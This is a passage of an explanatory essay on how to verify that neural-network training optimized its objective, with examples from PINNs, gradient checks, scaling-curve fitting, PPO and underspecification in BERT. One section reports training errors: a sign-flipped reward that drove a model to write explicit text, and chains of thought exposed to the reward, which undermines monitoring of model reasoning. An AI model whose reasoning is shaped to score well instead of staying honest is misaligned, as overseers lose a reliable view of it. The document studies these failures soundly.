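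Better optimizers have made a large difference on harder equations. *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, 2026) applied PINNs to a problem in fluid flow. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, typically stalled at a mean squared residual of about 10⁻⁴. SS-eSOAP, a newer optimizer that takes account of the curvature of the loss, reached about 10⁻⁶ with 15% more computing per step, and SS-Broyden, which needs more computing than SS-eSOAP, reached about 10⁻¹⁰. These results do not show how SS-eSOAP or SS-Broyden would do on the convection test.

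Skilled people can also tailor the method to one problem. Michael Mahoney, who worked on the 2021 paper, acknowledges this in an account published by Berkeley Lab, but he objects that such fixes do not fit standard machine-learning practice, which makes the method hard to scale. The most accurate PINNs so far support his point, since their designers built a great deal of mathematics into each one.

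### Residuals near machine precision

Mathematicians do not know whether some of the basic equations of fluid motion allow a smooth flow to develop infinite velocities or gradients in a finite time, an event called a *singularity*, or blowup. An unstable singularity needs perfectly tuned starting conditions, because the slightest disturbance steers the flow away from it. This makes it very hard to find by simulating the flow forward in time.

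In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) used PINNs to look for these flows in three systems of fluid equations. They first rescaled space and time around the moment of blowup, which turns the flow into a fixed profile that obeys an equation without time in it. The network only has to represent that profile, but the equation also contains an unknown number, the scaling rate, which must also be found.

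For two solutions of a simplified one-dimensional model, the largest residual on a dense grid of test points was about 10⁻¹³, close to the rounding limit of standard double-precision arithmetic. For most of the other solutions it was between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷. Adam and another standard optimizer were not accurate enough. The networks had at most tens of thousands of parameters, few enough to use a Gauss-Newton optimizer that estimates the full curvature matrix. This optimizer reached a residual of 10⁻⁸ in about three hours on one graphics processor. For the one-dimensional model, a second network, trained to correct the first one's remaining error, reduced the residual by another five orders of magnitude. The researchers had also built known symmetries and the flow's behavior at great distances into the architecture, and they do not present PINNs as general-purpose solvers.

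The error can be much larger than the residual when C_pde is large. In *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on the same equation with the same fixed scaling rate, varying only the random starting weights. Every run reached a residual of about 10⁻⁶, but the solutions differed from one another by about 10⁻⁴ on average, and by 10⁻³ where the profile was steep, so at least some of them had errors far larger than their residuals. The loss had put too much weight on the steep region. After the team divided the residual by the local gradient, both the residual and the disagreement between runs fell to about 10⁻⁸.

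The extra digits are meant for a computer-assisted proof, which starts from an approximate solution and shows that an exact one exists nearby. This works if the residual is within the limit set by the stability estimate. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou completed a proof of this kind for fluid equations with a boundary. A PINN had earlier found the same type of blowup numerically, but according to *Singularity Formation* (2026), the profile in the proof came from solving rescaled equations forward in time, so the proof should not be credited to PINNs.

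Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026), in *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, bounded the residual between collocation points as well as at them. A PINN found the shape of a steep water wave with a residual of about 10⁻⁷. The team refined it with further networks and a conventional equation solver, then fixed the result as a sum of cosines with 150 harmonics. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, showed that the residual is at most 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ everywhere on the wave. A curve like the rippled one for the rod would fail this check. The proof assistant Lean then checked the logic leading from the computed bounds to the theorem, but took the bounds as given.

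Shavit and colleagues note that they have not proved that an exact wave exists near their approximate one. They have the residual, but a proof would also require a stability estimate, which means bounding the inverse of the linearized equation and controlling the nonlinear remainder.

The blowup that Ganeshram and colleagues found for the Euler equations of frictionless flow in unbounded space is further from a proof. They converted the network to piecewise polynomials and rigorously bounded the residual at about 10⁻⁵ on average over the domain and 10⁻³ at the worst point, a hundred times larger. A companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026), sets out the stability argument, but its many explicit estimates still need rigorous certification, and some may need a better analysis first.

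### Checking without an answer key

The PINN researchers could make all these checks without knowing the solution. For example, the rippled curve for the rod has a loss of zero, but its residual at x = 0.45 is 16, so it does not satisfy the equation there. Calculating the residual requires the network, its second derivative and the heater strength, but no measured or known temperatures. Because the calculation takes so little computation, Mishra and Molinaro recommend testing the residual at a new set of random points, which serves as a test set without known answers.

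The courier cannot do this, because she has to know how long the 60 km ride takes to compute the loss on her model's prediction for it. The same holds for any objective built on recorded data. If the objective depends on human ratings, a person has to rate each new output, or the developers have to trust a second model's prediction of the rating.

A PINN can also be checked outside the region where it trained. Suppose a network learned the convection equation for times up to 1. Its outputs at time 2 may be nonsense, but the equation still applies there, so the residual is just as easy to compute. Bounding the error at time 2 requires the residual over the whole interval from 0 to 2, because earlier errors carry forward, but this can also be computed without measurements.

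A reward computed by a fixed rule comes closer to this than ratings do. Nobody has to judge whether a parcel arrived on time, so with a good street simulator, developers could score the route-planning software on as many new days as they liked. But unlike the residual, which is zero everywhere for a correct solution, the score for a day has no known target value. Developers also have no stability estimate from which to infer that software with a nearly perfect score behaves almost as its designers intended.

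## Checking that training optimized the stated objective

Developers of an ordinary learned model can check its training, even though they have no equation to compare its outputs with. The program may have optimized something other than the objective they wrote down, which corresponds to a coding error in a simulation. Or it may have optimized the right objective but stopped far from the optimum, as a solver can stop far from the exact solution.

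### Errors in the code for an objective

Suppose the courier writes her own gradient descent code and makes a mistake. The slope of her loss is (2/n) · Σ xᵢ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ), but her code leaves out the xᵢ in front of the bracket. Starting from w = 0, the faulty program still reduces the loss from 75.7 to 1.13 and settles at w = 4.17, which looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know that the answer should be 4.

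A *gradient check* exposes the slip. The tester moves w a little in each direction, divides the change in the loss by the distance between the two values of w, and compares the result with the slope that the code returns:

L′(w) ≈ (L(w + ε) − L(w − ε)) / 2ε.

At w = 0, with ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is −37.3, but the faulty code returns −16.7. For a neural network, the tester repeats this check on a sample of the weights, one at a time.

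A match means only that the slope is correct for the loss in the program. If the courier had typed the wrong loss and differentiated it correctly, the check would still pass. Most training software now derives the slopes automatically from the code for the loss, so the remaining errors tend to be in the loss itself or in the data fed to it.

Jakeman and colleagues recommend a test that covers more of the program. The tester gives the model random parameters, generates artificial data with it, trains a fresh copy on those data, and compares the recovered parameters or predictions with the known ones. As with a manufactured solution, the tester picks the answer first. The courier might pick w = 5, so that trips of 1, 2 and 3 km take 5, 10 and 15 minutes, and check whether training returns 5. If a bug paired each distance with the time of the next trip (and the last distance with the first time),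 training would return 3.93. A gradient check would miss this bug because the slope is correct for the scrambled data.

The recovery test also misses some faults, including the missing xᵢ. At w = 5 every prediction error is zero, so it doesn't matter what the code multiplies the errors by, and the faulty program also returns 5. The courier therefore needs both tests.

In a large network, comparing predictions makes more sense than comparing parameters, since many sets of weights compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units, for example, leaves the function unchanged. A failed recovery is also harder to interpret, because the optimizer may have got stuck even though the code has no bug.

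### Rewards that differed from the intended ones

In reinforcement learning, training can optimize the wrong objective very well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how researchers used human ratings to train a language model to write in a chosen style. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the text that people rated worst. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the *KL penalty*, a term meant to keep the model's writing close to natural language, and the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories,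 which would let any rater stop a run that was going wrong.

Training had optimized the reward in the program well, so the run would have looked like a success if the researchers had checked only that. They would probably have found the reversed sign if they had used the program's reward to score a few obviously good and bad texts before training.

Other errors are much harder to see in a model's outputs. Anthropic reported one that affected its Claude models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, a technical error exposed about 8% of *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, to the reward function. Training could then favor reasoning that scored well, so the objective that ran covered more than the intended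 one. The error went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had already found a smaller error of the same kind in the training of Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that this should have prompted the company to rework its development process.

### Code that the written objective leaves out

Even without bugs, the written objective may describe only part of what the program does. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined two popular reinforcement-learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO. Both try to keep the model's behavior from changing much in each update. PPO does this through its objective, which clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities to a narrow range around 1. This removes the gain from moving the ratio further.

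The standard PPO program also contained nine details that its paper had mentioned only in passing or not at all. Some change the reward. For example, the program divides rewards by a running measure of their spread and limits them to a range such as −10 to 10. If the courier's software earned 12 points at a single stop for 12 punctual parcels, a limit of 10 would mean the last two added nothing to the reward. Other details, such as the choice of starting weights or a step size that shrinks over time, change how training proceeds.

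Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk or hop, using each algorithm with and without these details. The scores are total rewards averaged over at least 80 trained agents.

| Simulated robot | TRPO, plain | TRPO with details | PPO, plain | PPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2791 | 3050 | 2735 | 3292 |
| Hopper | 2043 | 2466 | 2142 | 2513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1030 | 674 | 806 |

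On the Hopper, the details improved PPO by 17% and TRPO by 21%, while switching algorithms changed the score by at most 99 points. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the core algorithm has little effect when both algorithms include the details or both omit them. That conclusion seems too strong for the Humanoid, where TRPO with the details beat PPO with the details by 224 points. Part of this gap may come from tuning, since the team searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but took PPO's from the standard program.

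The clipping was meant to keep the ratios within PPO's limit, but in the experiments they consistently exceeded it. At the start of each update the new and old versions are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect on the first step, whose size depends on the optimizer. After careful tuning, a version of PPO without clipping scored about as well as the standard one on Humanoid (831 against 806) but clearly worse on Walker2d.

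Programmers put all nine details there on purpose, so none is a bug. But a tester who compared the program with the published objective would find nine discrepancies and couldn't tell which mattered. Verifying such a program would require a specification that included these details.

### Three parts of the remaining error

Once the right objective is running, one can ask how close training came to the optimum. Learning theorists divide the answer into three parts. Let R be the expected loss, and consider four predictors: f*, the best of any kind; f_A, the best that the architecture can represent; f_n, the one in the architecture with the lowest loss on the training examples; and f̂, the one that training actually returned. Then

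R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f_A) − R(f*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_A)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_n)].

The brackets contain the *approximation error*, the *estimation error* and the *optimization error*, in that order. Estimation error is another name for sampling error.

The courier could calculate these only if she knew her training distribution. In a simplified version of her work, trips of 1, 2 and 3 km are equally common. A trip of x km takes 2 + 3x minutes on average, and traffic shortens it by one minute, leaves it unchanged or lengthens it by one minute, with equal probability. Her three records fit this pattern.

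| Predictor | For the courier | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best of any kind | 2 + 3x | 0.667 |
| Best of the form w·x | w = 3.86 | 1.238 |
| Lowest loss on the three records | w = 4 | 1.333 |
| Returned after two steps of training | w = 2.86 | 5.857 |

The approximation error is 0.571, because a line through the origin cannot account for the fixed 2 minutes in every trip. The estimation error is 0.095. The optimization error is the largest of the three, at 4.524, so the courier should keep training before she collects more records or changes her formula.

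### Why the lowest loss is usually unknown

To measure the optimization error on the training examples, developers need to know the lowest loss that the architecture could reach on them. They know it if a network trained on squared error reaches a loss of zero, because squared error cannot be negative. But a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and no model can always predict which one a writer will choose. For varied text, the lowest possible loss is therefore above zero, and nobody can calculate it.

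Computing the lowest training loss is not realistic either. For some very small networks the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This hardness result concerns the worst possible dataset, and gradient descent often does well on real ones, but developers cannot conclude from it that their own data are easy.

For a model with few parameters, *branch and bound* can show whether training came close to the lowest possible loss. Suppose the courier has found w = 4, with a loss of 1, and wants to rule out a much lower loss. If w lies between 0 and 2, the predictions for her three trips cannot exceed 2, 4 and 6 minutes. The true times were 5, 9 and 11, so the errors are at least 3, 5 and 5 minutes. The loss is therefore at least 19.7, and she can discard that range without searching it. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of only 0.08 for w between 3.5 and 4.5,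 but splitting that range at 4 raises the bounds to 0.67 and 0.42 for the two halves. By splitting further, she can bring the lowest bound as close to 1 as she likes.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used this technique on formulas with five parameters. Their worst-case bound on the number of steps grows as (1/ε)ᵈ, where d is the number of parameters and ε is how close to the minimum the result must be. With five parameters, ten times the precision could take 100,000 times as many steps. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and their program runs much faster in practice, but no similar program could handle a network with billions of weights.

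### Estimating a floor from scaling curves

Developers of large language models therefore estimate the lowest loss by extrapolation. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a *scaling curve* to the results. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in 2022 with over 400 models, and used what they learned to train a model called Chinchilla. One of their three methods fits the formula

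L(N, T) = F + A/N^α + B/T^β,

where N is the number of parameters in the model, T is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to be found. F is the floor that the loss approaches as both N and T grow. The term with N corresponds roughly to approximation error. The term with T mixes estimation and optimization error, since a model that trains on less text usually also takes fewer steps.

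Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit and got different constants. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published figure. Here are both fits for a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens in all (each entry rounded separately):

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
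|---|---|---|
| Floor, F | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Limited model size, 406.4/N^0.3392 or 482.01/N^0.3478 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Limited text, 410.7/T^0.2849 or 2085.43/T^0.3658 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The predicted losses differ by less than 3%. But the original fit puts the model 0.227 above the floor, while the corrected fit puts it 0.157 above, almost a third less. For this amount of compute, the optimal ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter under the original fit and about 20 under the corrected one. The lower ratio agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and with how they trained Chinchilla.

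The mistake was an optimization error. The fitting program minimized the average of the errors over all the training runs, where the sum would have worked. The average and the sum have exactly the same minimizer, so the objective was correct. But the average is hundreds of times smaller, and the small numbers triggered the optimizer's stopping rule too soon. Hoffmann's team confirmed this explanation. (The published constants were also rounded. Shortening 0.2849 to 0.28 alone raises the term for limited text by about 13% for a typical dataset.)

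The original results first looked suspicious because they were so precise. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. The range came from repeating the fit on resampled data. Each repetition had also stopped early, before its constants had moved far from their starting values, so the repetitions agreed with one another.

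The correction has not overturned the practical advice on model size and training text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that this advice holds up under various changes to the analysis. The floor is less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of the 0.157 gap between the model and the floor.

Even without early stopping, these fits may miss the minimum. The usual procedure starts an optimizer from a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best result, with no indication of how much better another result could be. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied branch and bound to four published sets of training runs and found that a standard-sized grid gave a fitting error 2% to 180% above the minimum. A perfect optimizer would still leave uncertainty. In an artificial example, they found two curves within 1% of the best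 possible fit. When extended to 300 times the largest amount of computing in the data, these curves differed by a factor of 75 in the computing needed to reach a given loss.

A scaling curve also compares a model only with others trained in the same way. A run that lands on the curve went about as well as its predecessors. A bug that all the runs shared, or an optimizer that always stalled at the same point, would raise the whole curve without making any run look unusual.

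### Tests without a known convergence rate

Engineers can check a simulation more rigorously because theory predicts how fast its error should shrink as they refine it. Most neural networks have no known convergence rate and no general procedure for refinement. Jakeman and colleagues add a third obstacle: the error often stops falling because the optimizer has reached a local minimum or a *saddle point*, where the slope is zero but the loss could still fall in some directions.

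Some learned models avoid these obstacles. A polynomial fitted by least squares has almost no optimization error, and Gaussian processes, a statistical method for smooth interpolation, have enough theory behind them to be tested by convergence. For other models, Jakeman and colleagues recommend that developers test whether training recovers a known model, and retrain with different samples of the data, random seeds and starting weights to see how much the error varies. They also recommend increasing the amount of data and the size of the model where possible, and reporting how the error changes even if no theory predicts it. For example, finding that a fixed network's error falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows can help developers decide whether to improve the network.

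They would run these tests on simple artificial problems to verify the code and on realistic benchmarks to verify the solution. If a full set of runs on realistic problems takes too much compute, they would concentrate on the model size and amount of data intended for use.

These are useful tests, but agreement between runs is weak evidence that training has reached an optimum. The repeated Chinchilla fits agreed closely because the optimizer had made little progress in any of them. It would be stronger evidence if the loss hardly changed when some of the runs were continued for much longer or repeated with a different optimizer.

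Most developers currently verify a learned model by measuring its loss on held-out data. This has a solid mathematical basis. If each example has a loss between 0 and 1, the n test examples are independent draws from the training distribution, and nobody used them in choosing the model, then

P(|test loss − expected loss| ≥ t) ≤ 2·e^(−2nt²).

With 10,000 test examples, the probability that the estimate is off by 0.02 or more is below 0.0007. This assumes that nobody used the test examples in building the model. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that one can really use a test set only once, because a developer who looks at the result, adjusts the model and tests again has begun to use the test data to choose the model.

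Jakeman and colleagues consider held-out error insufficient as solution verification because it does not measure how more data or a more complex model would change the error. In the simplified example, a large enough test set would give the courier a loss of about 5.86 after two steps of training. That loss accurately measures her model's error, but it doesn't show that more training would remove most of it. The test loss is enough if she only wants to know how well the model will do on trips like those in her records. To find out whether training optimized the objective, she has to train for longer and see whether the loss falls.

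### When developers don't want the exact optimum

Stopping training early can improve a learned model, whereas stopping a simulation's solver early only adds error, which is why Roy's rule of thumb keeps that error so small. After five steps of gradient descent, the courier has w = 3.83 and a loss of 1.14 on the three records, higher than the minimum of 1. But in the simplified version of her work, the expected loss is 1.242, lower than the 1.333 she would get by training to the end, so the optimization error measured by expected loss is negative.

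Stopping early helps here because the three records happened to include a slow trip, which made the best w for the records slightly too high. If they had included a fast trip, stopping early could have made the model worse. A large network can fit accidental features of its examples in many ways, so developers often watch the loss on separate data during training and stop when it begins to rise.

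A more explicit method is *regularization*, which usually means adding a penalty to the objective. If the courier minimizes L(w) + λw² with λ = 0.21, she gets w = 3.83 again, this time by training to the end. Training with a penalty is easier to verify because the penalty is part of the written objective, and one can check whether training reached its minimum. With early stopping, the written objective still has its minimum at 4, which nobody wants. The specification then has to include the starting point, step size and stopping rule, and verifying the model means checking that the program followed this procedure.

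A low training loss is not a goal in itself, because a network can reach one without learning anything that applies to new data. Grote and colleagues note that a deep network trained on white noise will fit its training sample very well and then fail badly on new samples. If someone labeled a thousand photographs "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin, a big enough network could memorize every label and bring its loss close to zero. Its developers could verify the code and confirm that training had reached the optimum, but the network would be right only about half the time on new photographs labeled the same way.

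Statistical learning theory explains this in terms of *capacity*, which is roughly how much the best-fitting function changes when the data change a little. A straight line has low capacity because moving one point hardly tilts it. With enough examples for the model's capacity, a model that fits the training data well will probably also fit new data from the same source. Grote and colleagues observe that developers of deep networks commonly use models of unbounded capacity, for which the theory provides no useful guarantee, so they have to rely on test data.

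Good test data would expose the network trained on coin tosses, but not the network that learned ordinary "or" from three of the four cases of "exclusive or". A gradient check would pass, and because the training loss is zero, the developers don't need a scaling curve to estimate the lowest possible loss. Test examples from the same source never have two ones either, so the test loss is also zero. A penalty on large weights would favor the wrong network, since its last coefficient is −1 and the correct network's is −2. The developers could correctly claim that the program optimized the objective they wrote, that it reached the minimum, and that the network will keep giving the right answers on inputs like those it trained on.

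## Why equal training loss does not mean the same model

The networks for "or" and "exclusive or" tied for the lowest loss. A model with only two weights shows how such a tie can occur among many models, and what decides which of them training returns.

### A line of perfect models

The courier wants a program to report the temperature inside her cargo box. A thermometer inside the box reads x₁ degrees and one outside reads x₂. Her model is

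prediction = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂,

and the target is x₁, so the weights she wants are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. But she made all her records with the lid open, and x₁ equals x₂ in every one of them.

When both thermometers read x, the model predicts (w₁ + w₂)·x and is off by (w₁ + w₂ − 1)·x. Her loss is therefore

L(w₁, w₂) = m · (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²,

where m is the average of x² over the records. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has a loss of zero. More records with the lid open would change m but not the set of minimizers, and all of these pairs would also get a perfect score on a test set of such records.

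One frosty evening she closes the lid. It is 1 degree inside the box and −1 outside.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Training loss | Prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Only the first prediction is right. Other weights that minimize the training loss can give predictions that are wrong by any amount. For example, 50.5 and −49.5 also add up to 1, and with those weights the model predicts 100 degrees.

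Which pair does gradient descent find? Because x₁ and x₂ are equal in training, the loss has the same slope in both weights:

∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂w₂ = 2m(w₁ + w₂ − 1).

Each step therefore adds the same amount to both weights, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. With m = 1 and a step size of 0.1, training that starts at (0, 0) moves to (0.2, 0.2), then (0.32, 0.32), then (0.392, 0.392), and approaches (0.5, 0.5). If it starts at (0, 1), the slope is already zero and the weights stay there. If it starts at (0.6, −0.2), it ends at (0.9, 0.1).

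The difference w₁ − w₂ is also the model's prediction for (1, −1). Training does not change the prediction for that evening, however many records she collects with the lid open.

The rod equation had only one solution once its boundary conditions were specified. Here, a single record with the lid closed would be enough to determine the weights. For weights that add up to 1, the error on a record is w₂·(x₂ − x₁), so if the two readings differ, the error is zero only when w₂ is zero.

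### How gradient descent chooses

*Inductive bias* is whatever favors some minimizers over others, and it is often helpful. It can come from the architecture, the optimizer, the starting weights or the order of the data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that a large network usually has many minimizers, most of which would do badly on new data, but that gradient descent tends to find one that does well.

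In a few cases mathematicians know exactly what the bias is. For a linear model with squared error and too few data to determine the weights, gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the minimizer with the smallest sum of squared weights. That is why the courier gets (0.5, 0.5), whose squares add up to 0.5, rather than (1, 0), whose squares add up to 1.

Soudry and colleagues proved a less obvious result about classification. Suppose the courier only wants to know whether the box is above or below freezing. Each record has a label y, which is +1 for above and −1 for below, and the model answers with the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. The *logistic loss* on a record is

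log(1 + e^(−u)), where u = y·(w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂).

A positive u means a correct answer. If some choice of weights classifies every record correctly, the data are *linearly separable*, and then the loss has no minimizer at all. Doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. The sign of the answer depends only on the ratio of the weights, so what matters is the direction in which they grow. For any separable data, any starting point and any sufficiently small step size, the weights after t steps are

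w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) grows far more slowly than log t, if it grows at all. The vector ŵ is the smallest set of weights for which u is at least 1 on every record. Geometrically, it puts the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, which is known as the *maximum margin*. The loss contains no such requirement. It arises because, as the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the slope, and the steps of gradient descent add up to a combination of those examples.

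This bias can turn a correct model into a wrong one. Suppose the courier has two records, both taken with the lid open, one at 1 degree and one at −1, and training starts from the weights she wants, (1, 0). The loss is 0.313. The model classifies both records correctly, as well as an evening with 1 degree inside and −3 outside, since 1·1 + 0·(−3) is positive. For these records ŵ is (0.5, 0.5), so training pushes the ratio of the two weights toward 1. After training has added s to each weight, the sum for that evening is 1 − 2s. The sum reaches zero when the loss has fallen to 0.127, and any further training makes the model wrongly classify the box as below freezing, even though the loss keeps falling and the model still classifies both training records correctly.

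The model approaches the maximum margin very slowly. The loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance from the final direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving the loss takes about twice as many steps, while halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. A model can therefore keep changing long after its loss has become negligible.

The result applies only to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam has a different bias. It covers linear classifiers and, under restrictive conditions, a single layer of a deep network. Developers of larger models have to find the bias mostly by experiment.

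### An epidemic with two unknown numbers

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where the objective favors the wrong model. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink carried information about the surgeon's judgment, so the model with the lowest loss had to use it. When a procedure is underspecified, the desired model has as low a loss as any other, but the procedure may return a different one.

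Governing equations do not rule this out. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard set of differential equations and then fitted the same equations to the early case numbers, so there was no doubt that the equations were correct. They had two unknown numbers to find: the transmission rate β, and D, the average time for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

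β − 1/D,

and the early data determine only this difference. Take β = 1.25 per day with D = 1 day, and β = 0.3 with D = 20. Both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day, with cases doubling about every 2.8 days. But solving the equations to the end gives a peak at which 2% of the population is infected in the first case and 53% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D in gradient descent. A perfect solver would not have removed this dependence, because each forecast was already a correct solution of the equations for its own parameter values. Epidemiologists constrain the parameters with other evidence, such as the course of the illness in patients for D and people's contact patterns for β.

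### One hundred copies of BERT

The clearest demonstration for neural networks is an experiment with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times, each time starting from the same copy and training it further to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The examples came from a large collection called MNLI. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

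On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also mostly made the same mistakes. Any two models gave the same answer on about 93% of the examples, and 526 of the 9,815 examples were misclassified by all 100.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. This often works on ordinary text, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". In the sentence pairs below, the first sentence never implies the second, and random guessing would score 50%.

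| Type of sentence pair | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 67% | 33% |
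| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A developer looking only at the MNLI scores would have had no reason to prefer one of these models to another, yet some of them got every swapped sentence wrong, while the best got two thirds right.

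The passive sentences are an exception, because all 100 models failed on them. Whatever the runs had in common, such as the original BERT weights or the training examples, pushed them all toward the same wrong answer. Similarly, if the courier always started training at (0, 0), she would get (0.5, 0.5) every time, but that agreement would not be evidence that the model was right.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that the optimizer is about equally likely to reach, so small chance differences between training runs determine where each model ends up. Later work fits this explanation. Juneja and colleagues (2022), as reported in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), divided the 100 models into those that handled word overlap relatively well and those that failed badly. They found that the two groups lay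 in separate basins with equally low loss and a region of higher loss between them.

McCoy and colleagues propose making the results more consistent by using either models with a stronger inductive bias or training sets that cover more kinds of sentence. The broader training sets would include sentences on which rules that fit BERT's original training data equally well give different answers.

### Retraining on images and medical data

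D'Amour and colleagues reproduced the BERT result and found that the random choices in BERT's original training also mattered, as McCoy and colleagues had guessed. They applied the same method to several other kinds of model. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million images. The table gives the mean accuracy on each set of test images, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

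| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ImageNet) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Unusual settings and angles (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to its accuracy on damaged ones. Still, the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure, because every copy did badly on pixelated images. Accuracy fell by about 56 percentage points on average, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points.

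In other applications the differences between copies mattered more. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and accuracy was always between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the correlation between a model's choices and the share of women in each occupation in the United States ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A model that follows these shares might link "she" to a nurse when the grammar points to someone else. The performance of ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set.

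Part of the variation in test error between training runs comes from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points, but after allowing for the limited number of test examples, the estimated standard deviation over the whole training distribution was only 0.21. The top 15% of seeds on one held-out set beat the average on another by just 0.09 points, so their apparent advantage was mostly luck. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between the trained models.

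This is a good reason to be careful with small differences between runs, such as those on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues found that the spread there was significantly larger than they would expect if errors fell randomly among the copies. Chance in the choice of test sentences could not plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66%.

These models are small by current standards (the largest version of BERT has 340 million parameters), so we can't infer the size of the spread in today's language models from the 2019 results. More data and larger models do improve accuracy on altered images. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every set, but its copies still differed. Scale also does not generally solve the problem in the two-weight example, because training records made only with the lid open contain no evidence about a closed box, even if the model is larger.

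### Putting the whole procedure into the specification

A defender of the analogy with simulation could reply that the "equation" includes both the objective and the developers' choices of data, architecture, optimizer, step size, starting weights and seed. Together, these would determine a single model. For example, gradient descent on these records starting from (0, 1) can only end at (0, 1).

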